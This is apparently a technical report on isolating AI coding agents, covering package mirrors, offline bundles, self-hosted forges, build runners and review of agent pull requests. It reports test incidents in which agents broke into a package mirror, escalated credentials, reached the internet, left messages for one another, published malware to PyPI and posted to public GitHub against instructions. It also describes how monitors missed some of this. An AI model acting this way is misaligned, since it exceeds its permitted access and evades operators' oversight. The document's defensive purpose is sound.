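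When the model was reminded which systems the task covered immediately before its next action, it stopped in 90% of cases. If it had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. The PyPI run lasted nearly 1,900 actions, so a single sentence about scope at the start might have had little effect by the end.

These results are hard to explain as an honest mistake by the model. They are limited, however, because Anthropic used AI models to classify most of the responses, and because a run restarted partway through still contains the model's earlier bad behaviour, which may encourage more of it. In full simulations of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

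OpenAI has some evidence of its own that the model's instructions matter. In the tests that led to the breach, the agents ran without the safeguards in customers' versions. OpenAI later built a test of how often agents attack infrastructure outside their task. It reports that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold with its production harness and system prompt. The finding is preliminary. OpenAI attributes it to ChatGPT's harness in one passage and to Codex's in another, gives no underlying rates, and changed the harness and the prompt together, so it is unclear which one helped. "Can fall" may also describe the best result rather than the usual one.

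Even if the figure is right, a weak sandbox would still be unsafe. A hundredfold drop would leave seven of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face. Those seven might have achieved much less without the others, but one agent was enough to find the 14 credentials, and one was enough to publish malware on PyPI. A drop of that size is valuable in everyday use, where most agents have no reason to attack anything, but it is less reassuring when a developer runs tens of thousands of agents at once on tasks that some of them cannot complete.

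The two companies also disagree somewhat on how much monitoring would have helped. OpenAI says its current system, which reads the reasoning that models write before they act, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Anthropic tried a similar monitor on its own incidents, and it missed the PyPI upload because it accepted the model's mistaken reasoning that everything was simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. Both companies ran these checks on incidents they already understood, so the results probably overstate how well the monitors work. A monitor that relies on a model's reasoning also needs independent evidence of where the model's traffic is going. In the PyPI case, a record of connections to the real internet would have shown that the upload was not simulated.

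## Installing dependencies without a route to the internet, since July 2026

OpenAI's agents reached the internet through the service meant to let them work without internet access. Most coding agents still need to install dependencies, and operators can supply packages in several ways without connecting the agent to a public registry. These methods differ mainly in where the internet connection is and who decides which package versions the agent can see.

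To compare them, suppose an agent is working on a JavaScript project that reads XML files, and it runs `npm install sax`. In this invented example, sax 2.1.0 came out yesterday and 2.0.0 came out two months ago.

### Five ways to supply a package

A caching proxy needs the least preparation. One line in the project's settings replaces the registry's address with the proxy's. When the agent requests the sax package, the proxy gets the current list of versions from npm and passes it on. The package manager in the sandbox picks 2.1.0, and the proxy downloads that version, keeps a copy and sends it to the agent.

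ecosyste.ms' *Package registry proxy* gives the settings for a public proxy of this kind. It can hide releases from the last one, three or seven days, in which case the agent would get 2.0.0. Using a proxy can also weaken other protections. For Elixir's registry, Hex, anyone who wants the waiting period must turn off the signature check, because the proxy alters a list that the registry has signed. The suggested setting for Go falls back to a module's source repository when the proxy doesn't have the module. In a closed sandbox the fallback fails, but in a sandbox with a looser allowlist it bypasses the proxy, so it is better left out.

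With a mirror of approved versions, a person or an automatic check decides in advance what the agent may install. Once sax 2.0.0 is approved, a separate program downloads it, along with any dependencies, and copies the files to the mirror. Version 2.0.0 is then the only version of sax available to the agent's package manager. The mirror never has to contact the internet, because the downloading program does that, and the agent can't reach that program. The mirror can even be a plain web server, with no accounts or plug-ins to attack. The drawback is the work of approval, which has to cover transitive dependencies and must be repeated for every update.

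A snapshot presents the registry as it stood on a chosen date, so the package manager can choose only from versions that existed then. The same request gives the same result next month, which makes runs easier to compare. But nobody has examined the individual packages, so the snapshot includes any malware that was in the registry that day, and it lacks every security fix released since.

An operator can also imitate a snapshot by filtering a live registry by date. This saves storage, but unlike a service that stores copies, the filtering service needs an internet connection and loses any package that its author deletes from the registry, as happened with left-pad on npm.

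An offline bundle removes the service altogether. Before the agent starts, a program outside the sandbox downloads the exact files in the project's lockfile, checks their hashes and puts them in a folder. The agent then works from that folder without any network:

```bash
# Outside the sandbox, with network access
npm ci --ignore-scripts --cache ./bundle

# Inside the sandbox, with no network
npm ci --offline --cache ./bundle
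```

The sboxd documentation rates installing from local files with no network as the strongest of the tool's options. The tool's allowlist blocks name lookups for hosts that aren't on it, so a script can get past it by connecting directly to a server's numeric address. With no network, the script can't reach any address.

If the lockfile doesn't include sax, the agent's install fails. The agent can add sax to the lockfile, but it can't add the package itself to the bundle. The program that prepares the next bundle should download only from known registries, because an agent could have changed the addresses in the lockfile.

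A two-phase install allows live downloads, but not while package code is running. sboxd gives two commands for npm, shown here with sax added:

```bash
npm install --ignore-scripts sax   # can reach the registry, runs no package scripts
npm rebuild                        # runs the scripts, has no network
```

The agent gets sax 2.1.0, as it would through a caching proxy. Packages whose scripts download build tools can fail in the second phase. With pip, the first phase should accept only prebuilt wheels, because source packages can run code during that phase.

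sboxd recognises the download command by how it begins and accepts any options after that. This is adequate against a malicious package, which doesn't control the command. A hostile agent does control it and could add options of its own. For an untrusted agent, a program outside the sandbox should run the first phase and accept nothing except a package name and a version.

Homebrew's version of this split also makes caches read-only during the install phase, according to Nesbitt, so a package's code can't alter files that a later install will use. Homebrew warns in its release notes that sandboxing "cannot make untrusted software safe to run", so somebody still has to check what the second phase produces.

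| Design | What the agent can contact | What can reach the internet | Who chooses the version of sax | What happens if sax is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caching proxy | The proxy | The proxy, at any time | The package manager, from all public versions (2.1.0) | The proxy fetches it immediately |
| Approved versions | The mirror | A separate downloading program | Whoever approves packages (2.0.0) | The install fails until somebody approves it |
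| Dated snapshot, stored | The snapshot server | The program that makes the snapshot | The package manager, from versions that existed on the date (2.0.0) | The install fails until the operator makes a later snapshot |
| Offline bundle | Nothing | The program that prepares the bundle | The lockfile | The install fails until somebody updates the lockfile and the bundle |
| Two-phase install | Nothing, if a separate program does the downloading | The download phase | The package manager, from all public versions (2.1.0) | The next download phase fetches it |

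### Why a mirror passes on its network access

An allowlist gives an AI agent "the reach of any destination it can take over", according to GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026). A package mirror, for example, is a server with accounts, software flaws and often an internet connection, which an agent can use if it takes control of the mirror. GitLab says people usually judge each entry by what data could leave through it. A mirror looks safe by that standard because it mostly sends files to the agent.

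A sandbox can have a route to the internet through a chain of services. If it may contact a mirror, the mirror may contact a build server, and the build server may contact the internet, an agent can get online by breaking into the mirror and then the build server. An operator therefore has to follow every permitted connection to its end to learn what the sandbox can reach. OpenAI calls such indirect routes "transitive" and now forbids them, along with direct access, for high-risk workloads.

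A caching proxy always has this weakness because it needs an outside connection to work. A mirror of approved versions or a stored snapshot has it only if the machine that serves the agents also downloads the packages. Separating the two jobs requires one extra machine, which seems well worth it.

GitLab adds that ordinary build runners and hosted sandboxes have the same structure, so the problem extends beyond laboratories that test models for hacking ability.

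### Hardening a mirror

GitLab's first recommendation is to block every function of the mirror that a build doesn't use. Builds only download files, so they never need the administration pages, the settings or the function that renews credentials.

Blocking known routes to the internet is not enough, as OpenAI found with its rebuilt mirror. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on the mirror's first day, but agents got out on 8 July through a different flaw. A day later, the agents found that the mirror's web interface would still issue year-long access tokens to callers without an account. The repair did stop their later attempts to become administrators.

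Permitting only the routes that downloads need is safer. A small proxy in front of the mirror can do this by allowing only GET requests for package lists and files. This rule would have blocked the folder requests that the agents used for their second message board, but it might not have kept them off the internet. A caching proxy normally fetches outside files on request, and an agent may be able to reach a flaw in that function through a permitted route.

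Each run should also have its own read-only credential, which expires when the run ends. OpenAI's containers shared a single credential. With separate credentials, an operator can tell from the mirror's records which run sent a request, and can cut off one agent without stopping the others.

Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a sandbox that receives a token proving its identity and exchanges it for a very short-lived access token. The operator can cancel the identity token once the agent finishes. Many services don't accept such tokens. If the mirror is one of them, a proxy outside the sandbox can add the mirror's credential.

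A read-only credential restricts an agent only if the mirror checks it properly. In June, OpenAI's agents turned one into an administrator's credential because Artifactory didn't verify a token's signature. That flaw scores 8.8 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale.

The mirror's own connections also need limits, and GitLab recommends letting it reach only the registries it serves. This would greatly reduce what an agent gains by taking over the mirror, but an agent with a credential could still publish to npm, because npm uses the same address for uploads and downloads. A second proxy between the mirror and the internet can prevent this by allowing only download requests.

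OpenAI now requires two separate layers of network control for high-risk workloads, one belonging to the sandbox and the other to the surrounding cluster of machines. Neither the agent's workload nor a service it has taken over should be able to change either layer.

On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's outbound controls, the outer layer, blocked that attempt, but they permitted access to the mirror, and the agent then went through it.

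Two layers offer little extra protection when both make an exception for the same service. If each layer independently had a 1% chance of failing during a test, both would fail in one test out of 10,000. But if both layers permit traffic to a mirror that agents take over in 5% of tests, the agents get out in about 5% of tests. This is presumably why OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that remain reachable.

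GitLab considers a mirror easy to monitor because normal traffic is uniform, with short connections, small downloads and requests that mostly succeed. It suggests alerts for connections that stay open, large outbound transfers, any call to an administration function, and a run of requests for packages that don't exist. The last alert could also reveal an agent that is inventing package names.

OpenAI is adding tripwires (decoys that no legitimate task should touch) and automatic probes that regularly test whether the controls still work. It is also developing a tool that can stop all evaluations of a given type at once. The tool may matter more than another alert, because staff saw the alert of 27 June and let the test continue.

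### Why patching is not enough

In November 2026, two sets of flaws in package mirror software became public within days of each other. Nesbitt (2026) reports in *This Week in Package Management* that version 2.9.0 of Gemstash, a caching proxy for Ruby packages, fixes eight vulnerabilities. The worst scores 10.0 on CVSS and could let an attacker run code on the proxy without logging in.

That flaw was in how Gemstash loaded data from the registry behind it, so filtering the agents' requests might not have been enough. Installing the new version fixes it. The new version also requires operators to list any registry other than the default, and limits each registry response to 64 MiB and 300 seconds. The RubyGems team will still accept vulnerability reports and bug fixes, but 2.9.0 is the last version with new features. Anyone who relies on Gemstash should probably plan to replace it.

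The other flaw, nicknamed Java4Shell, was in OpenJDK, which runs most Java programs, including Artifactory. Help Net Security's *Java4Shell OpenJDK flaw* (2026) reports that Calif, which found the flaw, used it to take control of Artifactory in its default configuration without logging in. Oracle scored the flaw 8.1 and Calif scored it 9.2, but they used different versions of CVSS, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

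Java4Shell affects only certain recent Intel and AMD processors. Crashing a vulnerable server is easy, but taking control of one is much harder, and nobody had reported a real attack by 18 November. OpenJDK published a fix on 17 November. For operators who had to wait, GitLab's *Java4Shell* (2026) gives a setting that turns off the faulty optimisation but slightly slows one kind of decoding.

Many operators had to wait for a fix. Some details leaked before the planned disclosure, and each Java vendor released its fix on its own schedule, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Java4Shell Vulnerability Allows Remote Attacks on Major Java Apps*. GitLab found that Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8, 9 and 10 and the stable versions of Debian still had no fix on 19 November. Some applications also contain their own copy of Java, which GitLab's default container scan doesn't detect. An administrator could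 therefore update the system's Java and leave the mirror running on an old copy.

Operators have to patch published flaws because anyone can read about them. But patching doesn't protect against unreported flaws, and OpenAI's agents found several of those in one product. Limiting the mirror's connections works whichever flaw an agent uses. A compromised mirror could still serve altered packages, so the package manager should check every file against a lockfile whose hashes came from somewhere other than the mirror.

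### When an internal and a public package share a name

Many mirrors supply a company's internal packages as well as public ones, which brings back the risk of dependency confusion. The agent should have only the mirror's address, so that pip never chooses between two indexes. The mirror's configuration must then set which source has priority.

Suppose a company has an internal Python package called invoice-tools, at version 1.4, and a stranger publishes version 99.0 under the same name on PyPI. A mirror that merges the internal and public version lists would offer the stranger's version. A mirror that checks the internal registry first and falls back to PyPI will normally supply version 1.4, but it will go to PyPI if somebody deletes the internal package or if it treats an outage as a missing package. A better rule is to reserve internal names, so that the mirror never searches a public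 registry for invoice-tools and returns an error if the internal copy is unavailable.

With an offline bundle, the question arises only when someone creates or updates the lockfile. After that, a substituted package would not match the recorded hash. The machine that resolves the versions still needs the rule about reserved names.

Putting such rules on the mirror also protects against faults in the package manager. Nesbitt describes a bug in pnpm, another package manager for JavaScript. After someone changed the default registry, as they would to switch a project to a mirror, an install could skip pnpm's checks on a release's age and on whether to trust it. pnpm has fixed the bug, but an agent that can edit the project's settings might also be able to turn off such checks, while it can't edit the rules on a properly isolated mirror.

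### Letting the agent report a missing package

Any mirror with rules routinely refuses downloads. Jurković (2026), in *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old*, describes a company proxy that holds back new npm and PyPI releases for seven days. It refused 71 downloads in its first twelve days, and the ones Jurković looked at were normal releases of popular tools such as vite and rollup. A person whose download is refused can ask a colleague or wait, and an agent needs an equivalent of these options.

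OpenAI's blocked agents attacked the mirror. A simple reporting procedure would give an agent something permitted to do instead:

1. The mirror returns an error that says the package is unavailable and names the command for requesting it.
2. The agent runs that command with the package's name, the version and a short reason.
3. The agent finishes whatever it can do without the package, then stops and marks the task as blocked.
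4. A person, or a program outside the sandbox, checks that the package exists, that it comes from an approved source and that it has no known malware.
5. If the request passes, the operator adds the package to the mirror or the bundle and restarts the task.

The agent's standing instructions should mention the procedure. Otherwise the agent might distrust an unexplained error from the mirror, as DeepSeek distrusted some of YUL's messages.

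The request form is also a way out of the sandbox, so it should limit what an agent can enter. An agent could put stolen data in a package name or use the stated reason for the request to argue for a dangerous package. The checking program should look up a name on a public registry only after it passes a basic filter, and should treat the stated reason as information for a person, never as an instruction.

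During training, a correct report also has to receive a higher reward than a solution found by breaking into the package mirror, or the agent will learn to ignore the reporting form.

### When to use a live proxy and when to work offline

The best argument for a live proxy is that it provides security fixes soon after their release. An offline bundle made in October would not have contained November's fixes to Gemstash. Somebody has to notice the new release, update the lockfile, rebuild the bundle for each operating system and distribute it. Until they do, every agent keeps installing the old version. A live proxy needs much less attention, and agents can add dependencies without waiting.

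A live proxy is also almost unavoidable for updating dependencies, because nobody can know beforehand which versions the agent will need to try. A hardened proxy that hides very new releases, except urgent fixes, suits this task. A single developer is unlikely to want to run a server for one agent and can reasonably use a two-phase install instead.

The argument for an offline bundle is that it gives an agent no service to attack. A folder of files has no network connection to take over, and if each run gets its own copy, agents can't use it to leave messages for one another. The bundle may still contain a malicious package, which can't send anything out of the sandbox but can tamper with the code the agent is building. That code can then do harm when someone runs or publishes it.

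A bundle fits tasks with a known and stable set of dependencies, such as fixing a bug or building a release. It is also the right choice for testing a model's hacking ability, where the operator must assume that the agent will attack anything it can reach. OpenAI has moved in this direction by allowing its high-risk workloads to contact only a service that holds cached copies of internet content. Its other research workloads need case-by-case permission before that service will fetch anything live.

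Large training runs fall between these cases because thousands of tasks may need thousands of different packages. Preparing a bundle for each task would be a lot of work, and a live proxy would repeat the arrangement that failed in July. A stored snapshot on a server with no outbound connection gives the agents a wide choice of packages, although they can still attack the server or use it to communicate if it accepts anything beyond downloads. A mirror of approved versions is similar but suits a smaller, more stable set of projects, such as a company's own products, where people already review new dependencies.

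## Keeping an agent's code and test releases on a self-hosted forge

An agent that changes code needs somewhere to put the result. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), as quoted by thezvi, describes a model that OpenAI told to post its results only internally but that also posted them to public GitHub.

A self-hosted forge, such as Forgejo, Gitea or GitLab, runs on an organisation's own machines. The agent can use it to push code, run builds, publish trial versions and open pull requests for review, all without an account on a public service. Its sandbox can then limit network access to the language model, the package mirror and the forge. These network rules keep the agent off public GitHub, and the forge lets it do nearly all of its normal work within them.

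GitLab has a similar default for the agents it runs. According to its *Remote execution environment sandbox*, they can contact only their own machine, the GitLab instance and the GitLab service that directs them, unless someone adds the public registries. On GitLab.com, the instance is a public forge, so the same default allows much more access than on a company's own server.

### Accounts, branches and runners

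Forgejo's guide to securing its build system describes a hypothetical malicious user, Mallory, who wants to run code on the forge's machines, steal data and plant malware. Operators can read the guide as if the agent were Mallory, since malicious instructions in a README might be enough to make an agent behave that way.

The guide starts with who can reach the forge. An organisation can put the forge on a private network and close registration. It can also stop users from creating repositories or forking them (making their own copies):

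```ini
[service]
DISABLE_REGISTRATION = true

[repository]
MAX_CREATION_LIMIT = 0
ALLOW_FORK_WITHOUT_MAXIMUM_LIMIT = false
```

The last two settings matter for agents because a repository's owner controls its settings. An agent with its own fork could change settings there that it can't change in the original repository.

Each agent should have its own account, for the same reasons that each run should have its own credential for the package mirror. Its access token should cover only the repositories it works on. According to Forgejo's *Access Token Scope*, a token with write access to repositories can update files, create pull requests and change who else has access. A token can't do more than its account can, so the agent's account should be an ordinary contributor, not a repository administrator. A token for specific repositories can't delete or transfer them or edit their settings, according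 to notes in Forgejo's source code.

A branch is a separate line of changes in a repository, and the main branch usually holds the approved code. When main is protected, the agent can push to its own branches, but only a person can merge them into main. The forge should also cancel an approval when new commits arrive, because otherwise an agent could add code after the review.

Finally, every build should have a fresh runner. In Forgejo's ephemeral mode, the forge gives a runner one job and then removes the runner from its list, so a job that steals the runner's token can't use it to collect anyone else's jobs. This mode does not erase the machine, so the operator has to delete it separately. GitLab can run builds on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, where it creates a new group of containers for each job.

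### Copying public code in and sending approved code out

The forge can get the copies of public projects it needs without internet access. A separate import job can download a repository from a fixed list of addresses and push it to the forge. Agents can read the copy but can't start the job, add an address or write to the copy's main branch. A copied repository includes its build files, so the operator should turn off automatic builds until someone has checked those files. Otherwise, a stranger's commit could start a program on an internal runner.

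A person, or a service that acts only after a person's approval, fetches the approved commit from the forge and sends it to the public repository. The credential for the public repository is stored only on the machine that sends the commit, so neither the forge nor the agent has it.

A normal Git push sends a branch's whole history, including files that a later commit deleted. An agent could add a secret in one commit and remove it in the next, and a reviewer looking only at the final diff would miss it. The sender should combine the approved changes into one new commit, with a message that a person has read.

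### A bug fix from start to release candidate

Suppose a company maintains datefold, a fictional JavaScript date library. The public version, 2.4.0, turns 29 February into 1 March, and the company assigns an agent to fix the bug.

| Step | Who does it | Permission used |
|---|---|---|
| Copy version 2.4.0 from the public repository | Import job | Read the public repository; write to the internal copy |
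| Download the code | Agent | Read the datefold repository on the forge |
| Install the dependencies | Agent | Read the package mirror |
| Write a test for 29 February, fix the bug, run all tests | Agent | Write to the project folder in the sandbox |
| Push the branch `agent/leap-day` | Agent | Write to datefold's unprotected branches |
| Run the tests again | New runner | Use a temporary token for datefold; read the mirror |
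| Publish 2.4.1-rc1 | Agent | Write to the trial package registry |
| Try 2.4.1-rc1 in three internal projects | New runners | Read those projects, the mirror and the trial registry |
| Open a pull request and ask for review | Agent | Create pull requests in datefold |

None of these steps uses a public account or an npm credential. Forgejo creates the temporary token when a build starts and destroys it when the build ends. According to Forgejo, the token works only for the repository that started the build, and a build triggered by a pull request gets a token that can't write to the repository.

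The agent publishes the release candidate with a second token, which can write only to a registry for trial versions that other projects don't normally install from. The three test builds request 2.4.1-rc1 by its full address on the forge and get everything else from the mirror, so the internal and public versions of datefold can't be confused. These builds run code the agent wrote, so they need to be as isolated as the agent's own builds, even though the projects belong to other people.

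If the reviewer finds a problem, the agent pushes another commit and publishes 2.4.1-rc2. If the reviewer approves, the outward service takes only the commit and not the release candidate, because the agent built that package in its own sandbox and nothing guarantees that its contents match the commit. The attacker who put a backdoor in xz used the same kind of mismatch between a package and its source.

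### Build files that the agent can edit

The runner follows a build file in the repository, which Forgejo and GitHub call a workflow. Protecting the main branch does not stop an agent from changing the workflow. Forgejo's guide explains that anyone who can push a new, unprotected branch can add their own workflow to it, and the push will start that workflow. Blocking changes to workflows would help only a little, because the project's tests are programs too, and the agent is supposed to edit those.

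An operator should therefore assume that an agent with permission to push can run any program on the runner. GitLab's *Security for self-managed runners* similarly warns that anyone with the Developer role in a project could compromise the machine that hosts the runner, intentionally or not.

Removing the agent's write access and accepting its pull requests from a fork is safer, but Forgejo asks for approval only before a contributor's first pull request runs a workflow. Workflows in later pull requests run automatically, including any that those pull requests add. OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* considers the similar setting on GitHub a risk, because an attacker can submit a harmless correction first, and recommends requiring approval for every outside contribution. A harmless first pull request is even weaker evidence that later ones will be safe when it comes from an agent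 rather than a person, because the agent may read something malicious in between.

Secrets, the stored passwords or tokens that a forge gives to jobs, are the main thing to keep away from these builds. Forgejo and GitHub both try to remove secrets from build logs, but GitHub warns that this "is not a true security boundary", because a program can print a secret in a disguised form or send it somewhere directly. In September 2025, PyPI (2025) reported that attackers had edited workflows in many repositories to steal PyPI publishing tokens. It cancelled the affected tokens and found no sign that anyone had used them on PyPI.

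The datefold repository should hold no secrets. If a later job needs one, for example to sign a release, it can run from a separate repository that agents can't write to. On GitLab, an operator can also reserve a runner for protected branches.

The protection comes from the limited permissions of the token for the trial registry. Storing it as a secret, instead of giving it to the agent, would add little because the agent could edit the build to read the token.

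### The theft of build secrets from GitHub in November 2026

A large attack on GitHub showed that a token for editing code can also give access to the secrets used in builds. From 10 November, attackers used stolen tokens to add a script to other people's builds. The script collected the secrets and often deleted the record of the run within a minute. StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* found that the attackers did not exploit any flaw in GitHub's build system. Some of the tokens had been issued to an outside app that users had connected to their GitHub accounts. StepSecurity could not establish how the attackers got them.

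The attackers first checked each token by opening a harmless pull request. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) cites a count by the security company Aikido of 4,837 compromised accounts and 61,764 repositories with such a pull request, about 13 repositories per account. In 10,431 of the pull requests, the account didn't own the repository but had access as a collaborator or organisation member. Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* later reported about 66,500 pull requests and 1,970 confirmed cases (about 3%) in which the script ran and sent out credentials. The count covers only public repositories, but private ones were also affected.

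In at least two projects, automatic publishing then put the malicious code into new package versions. One was a PHP package, and anyone who installed or opened it should treat their machine as compromised. The other was a Go module, where the malicious code was only in a workflow file that Go never runs. The attackers seem to have wanted the secrets rather than the packages, but at least 50 of the compromised users also publish packages.

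The boundary between editing code and using the project's secrets failed. It would have held if the secrets had been available only to a job that required a person's approval and was outside the branches that the stolen tokens could change. Requiring a branch to pass automatic checks was not enough, because the script could forge a passing result.

Blocking the attackers' servers soon stopped working too, because by the morning of 12 November StepSecurity was seeing copies that sent the stolen data through Telegram instead. An allowlist on the runner would have blocked both routes.

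A forge on a private network would have been harder to attack this way, because a stolen token is useless to someone who can't reach the server. But an agent inside the network has a valid token and a connection to the forge. If its builds receive valuable secrets, self-hosting doesn't stop it from reading them.

### Privileged containers and the runner's network

Most self-hosted runners start each job in a container. Some teams turn on privileged mode, often because their builds create container images. GitLab warns that this effectively disables all the container's security mechanisms and could let a job take full control of the host machine. If a build needs privileged mode, GitLab recommends running each job in a separate virtual machine that is deleted afterward. That machine should never run an agent's unreviewed branch.

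Running jobs directly on the host is worse. Forgejo says runners that do this have "no real isolation". A job can copy the runner's identity file and use it to impersonate the runner and receive later jobs along with their secrets. The ephemeral mode described above prevents this impersonation.

By default, Forgejo's runner gives every job its own container network. Switching to the host's network lets jobs reach internal services on that machine, including those normally reachable only through a login page. Even with the default, a job can scan the rest of the office network, so the runners need their own firewalled network. According to GitLab's guide, most jobs need internet access to fetch dependencies, but an internal mirror makes this unnecessary.

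Agents can also use up a runner's time and resources by accident. By default, a Forgejo job can run for three hours, and a runner handles one job at a time. Eight jobs that never finish would occupy a runner for a day. Operators can limit each container's memory and processor use, but Forgejo has no limit on how many extra containers a job starts or how much it writes to disk. A shorter time limit and a quota for each agent would prevent most of these problems.

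A forge that runs the agent itself has the further weakness that the agent's sandbox can fail. GitLab's agents run as jobs on a runner, inside Anthropic's sandbox runtime. As in Claude Code, a job runs unprotected if the runtime can't start, unless an administrator requires the sandbox. Even then, GitLab says, isolation isn't guaranteed when a project supplies its own container image or setup script, because the project then controls which program runs as the sandbox. GitLab also suggests a firewall on the runner's host, which is the better control because nothing in the project can change it.

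### Shared storage and messages between agents

Builds often share storage to save time, which lets separate agents exchange data. If an operator lets Forgejo jobs use a shared folder, file permissions inside it offer no protection, because a job can easily run as administrator in its container. Forgejo's guide says to treat nothing in the folder as confidential, and to check its contents against something outside it before using them in an important build.

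GitLab describes two less obvious cases. A runner can keep a project's working copy between jobs, and anyone who can write to that copy can add code that runs in another user's build. A runner can also keep container images, so a user without access to a private image may get one that another user's job downloaded. Deleting the runner after each job prevents both, unless the cache is on a separate server.

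The safest cache is one that a trusted job fills and agents can only read. This makes builds slower, because agents can't save partial results for the next run. Giving each agent its own writable cache recovers much of the speed.

Even without shared storage, a forge gives agents many ways to communicate. OpenAI's agents had to misuse folder names in a package mirror to leave messages, but a forge has comments, branch names and package descriptions that are meant for others to read. This helps with ordinary maintenance, where one agent may need to review another's work. In an experiment that depends on agents working separately, each agent should see only its own repository and trial packages. If the agents might attack the forge itself, each run needs its own temporary forge or no forge at all.

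### Webhooks and the forge's own connections

A webhook is a message that a forge sends to a chosen web address after an event such as a push. The message includes text from the commit, so an agent that could create a webhook might send data out through the forge's internet connection. Creating a webhook on Forgejo requires administrator rights over the repository, which is another reason not to let agents own repositories.

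Forgejo by default allows webhooks to public addresses and blocks private ones. That protects internal services, but it is the reverse of what an isolated forge needs. An operator can name the permitted destination instead:

```ini
[webhook]
ALLOWED_HOST_LIST = reviews.example.internal
```

The program that receives the webhook also has to treat the message as untrusted, because the agent wrote part of it. A push should be able to notify a reviewer that work is ready, but not to trigger the outward service.

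Forges can also contact the internet to copy repositories in either direction, and an operator who turns these functions off one by one may miss some. Giving the forge's machine no route to the internet is simpler. After the Hugging Face breach, GitLab advised treating any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it faced the internet. For a forge, this means installing security releases quickly even though no outsider can connect to it.

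### A hosted forge with narrow tokens

All this is a lot of work for a small team. With a hosted forge such as GitHub, the provider repairs the server and, for its standard runners, supplies a new virtual machine for every job. *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026) notes that GitHub made many changes to its build system over the past year in response to several large attacks. A badly maintained private forge could easily be less safe than a hosted one.

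Narrow tokens also reduce the danger. A GitHub token can cover a single repository and omit permission to change workflow files, in which case GitHub rejects any push that edits one. Forgejo's guide describes no equally direct restriction. StepSecurity found that the November attackers sometimes put their code in ordinary scripts that existing builds already ran, which such a limit would not block. A narrow token is therefore much safer when those builds hold no secrets.

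The hosted forge's other weakness is that all its projects share one host name. If a rule based on the host name lets an agent contact github.com, the agent can reach every public project there, not only the company's repository. The agent's own token can't write to a stranger's repository, but a token it finds elsewhere might. A proxy that reads each request can restrict the agent to one repository, but it takes more setup. A private forge has its own host name, so a rule based on that name is enough.

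The provider can also be breached. StepSecurity reports that in May 2026 attackers used a malicious code-editor extension to compromise a GitHub employee's device and copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories. These were GitHub's own repositories, so the incident isn't evidence that customers' code was taken. A company that runs its own forge could be attacked the same way, through an employee's code editor.

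A hosted forge and a token with narrow permissions are a sensible choice for one agent working on a public package, if its builds contain no secrets and a person reviews each change. The code is already public, and the people who can review it already have accounts there. A self-hosted forge is worth the work when a company runs many agents, when the code is confidential, or when trial versions could do damage if a stranger installed them. The company can still keep its public repository on GitHub and let only the outward service write to it.

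## Checking an agent's change to a widely used package

When an agent opens a pull request for a package that thousands of projects use, whoever decides whether to merge it has to judge how the change will affect code that neither they nor the agent has seen. The first evidence is usually that the package's own tests pass.

### Why passing the tests is weak evidence

Tests cover the behaviour that somebody thought to write down. Users rely on much more, such as the wording of an error message, the order of results or the way a function treats malformed input. The more users a package has, the more of this unwritten behaviour someone depends on.

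Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser and can also install npm packages, is an unusually well-documented example. In May 2026 agents translated it from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the new version passed the entire test suite on six combinations of operating system and processor before Sumner merged it. On Linux the suite makes almost 1.4 million checks, and the agents hadn't deleted or skipped any tests. The translation still caused 19 known regressions, where something that had worked before stopped working. The team has since fixed them all.

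In one case, a line looked the same in both languages, but Rust leaves that kind of line out of release builds, so a feature for reloading web pages worked in debug builds and broke in release builds. In another case, the agents had left in a placeholder number, which cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects exceeded that limit.

People notice faults like these because something stops working. A weakened security check may produce no complaints at all. Suppose a package has a function that decides whether a host belongs to a company, and an agent simplifies it:

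```js
// Before
host === "example.com" || host.endsWith(".example.com")

// After
host.endsWith("example.com")
```

The tests check that the function accepts example.com and api.example.com and refuses other.org. Both versions pass, but the new one also accepts notexample.com, which a stranger could register. Every project that used the function successfully still can, because it accepts everything it accepted before. Only a test written with this kind of mistake in mind would fail.

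### Comparing interfaces and running dependents' tests

The easiest further check is to compare public interfaces. A program lists the functions, parameters and types that each version offers to other code, then reports whatever has disappeared or changed. Rust programmers can use cargo-semver-checks for this. This comparison would catch a renamed function but miss a fault in the host check, because that function still takes a host name and returns yes or no.

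A stronger check is to run the tests of packages that depend on the changed package. Rust's developers do this for the Rust compiler with a tool called Crater, which builds a large number of public Rust packages and runs their tests with both the old and the new compiler. A package's maintainers can do the same with two versions of their package. Some dependents' tests fail even with the old version, so a failure with the new version counts against the change only if the same test passed with the old one. Even then, it's worth repeating the test in case it is unreliable. The machines that run the tests need to be isolated because they execute code written by strangers.

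A popular package may have too many dependents to test. If a fault breaks a share *p* of them, testing *n* chosen at random finds it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects each dependent package with probability p, a test run on n dependents misses it only if all n are unaffected, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300, the probability of finding the fault is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

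| Share of dependents the fault breaks | 30 tested | 300 tested | 3,000 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

Many projects can test a sample of 300 dependents, which is good for finding common faults but much worse for finding rare ones. Rare faults can still affect a lot of people. The colors package had nearly 19,000 direct dependents, so a fault that affected 0.1% of them would break about 19 projects. A random sample of 300 would miss all 19 about three times in four.

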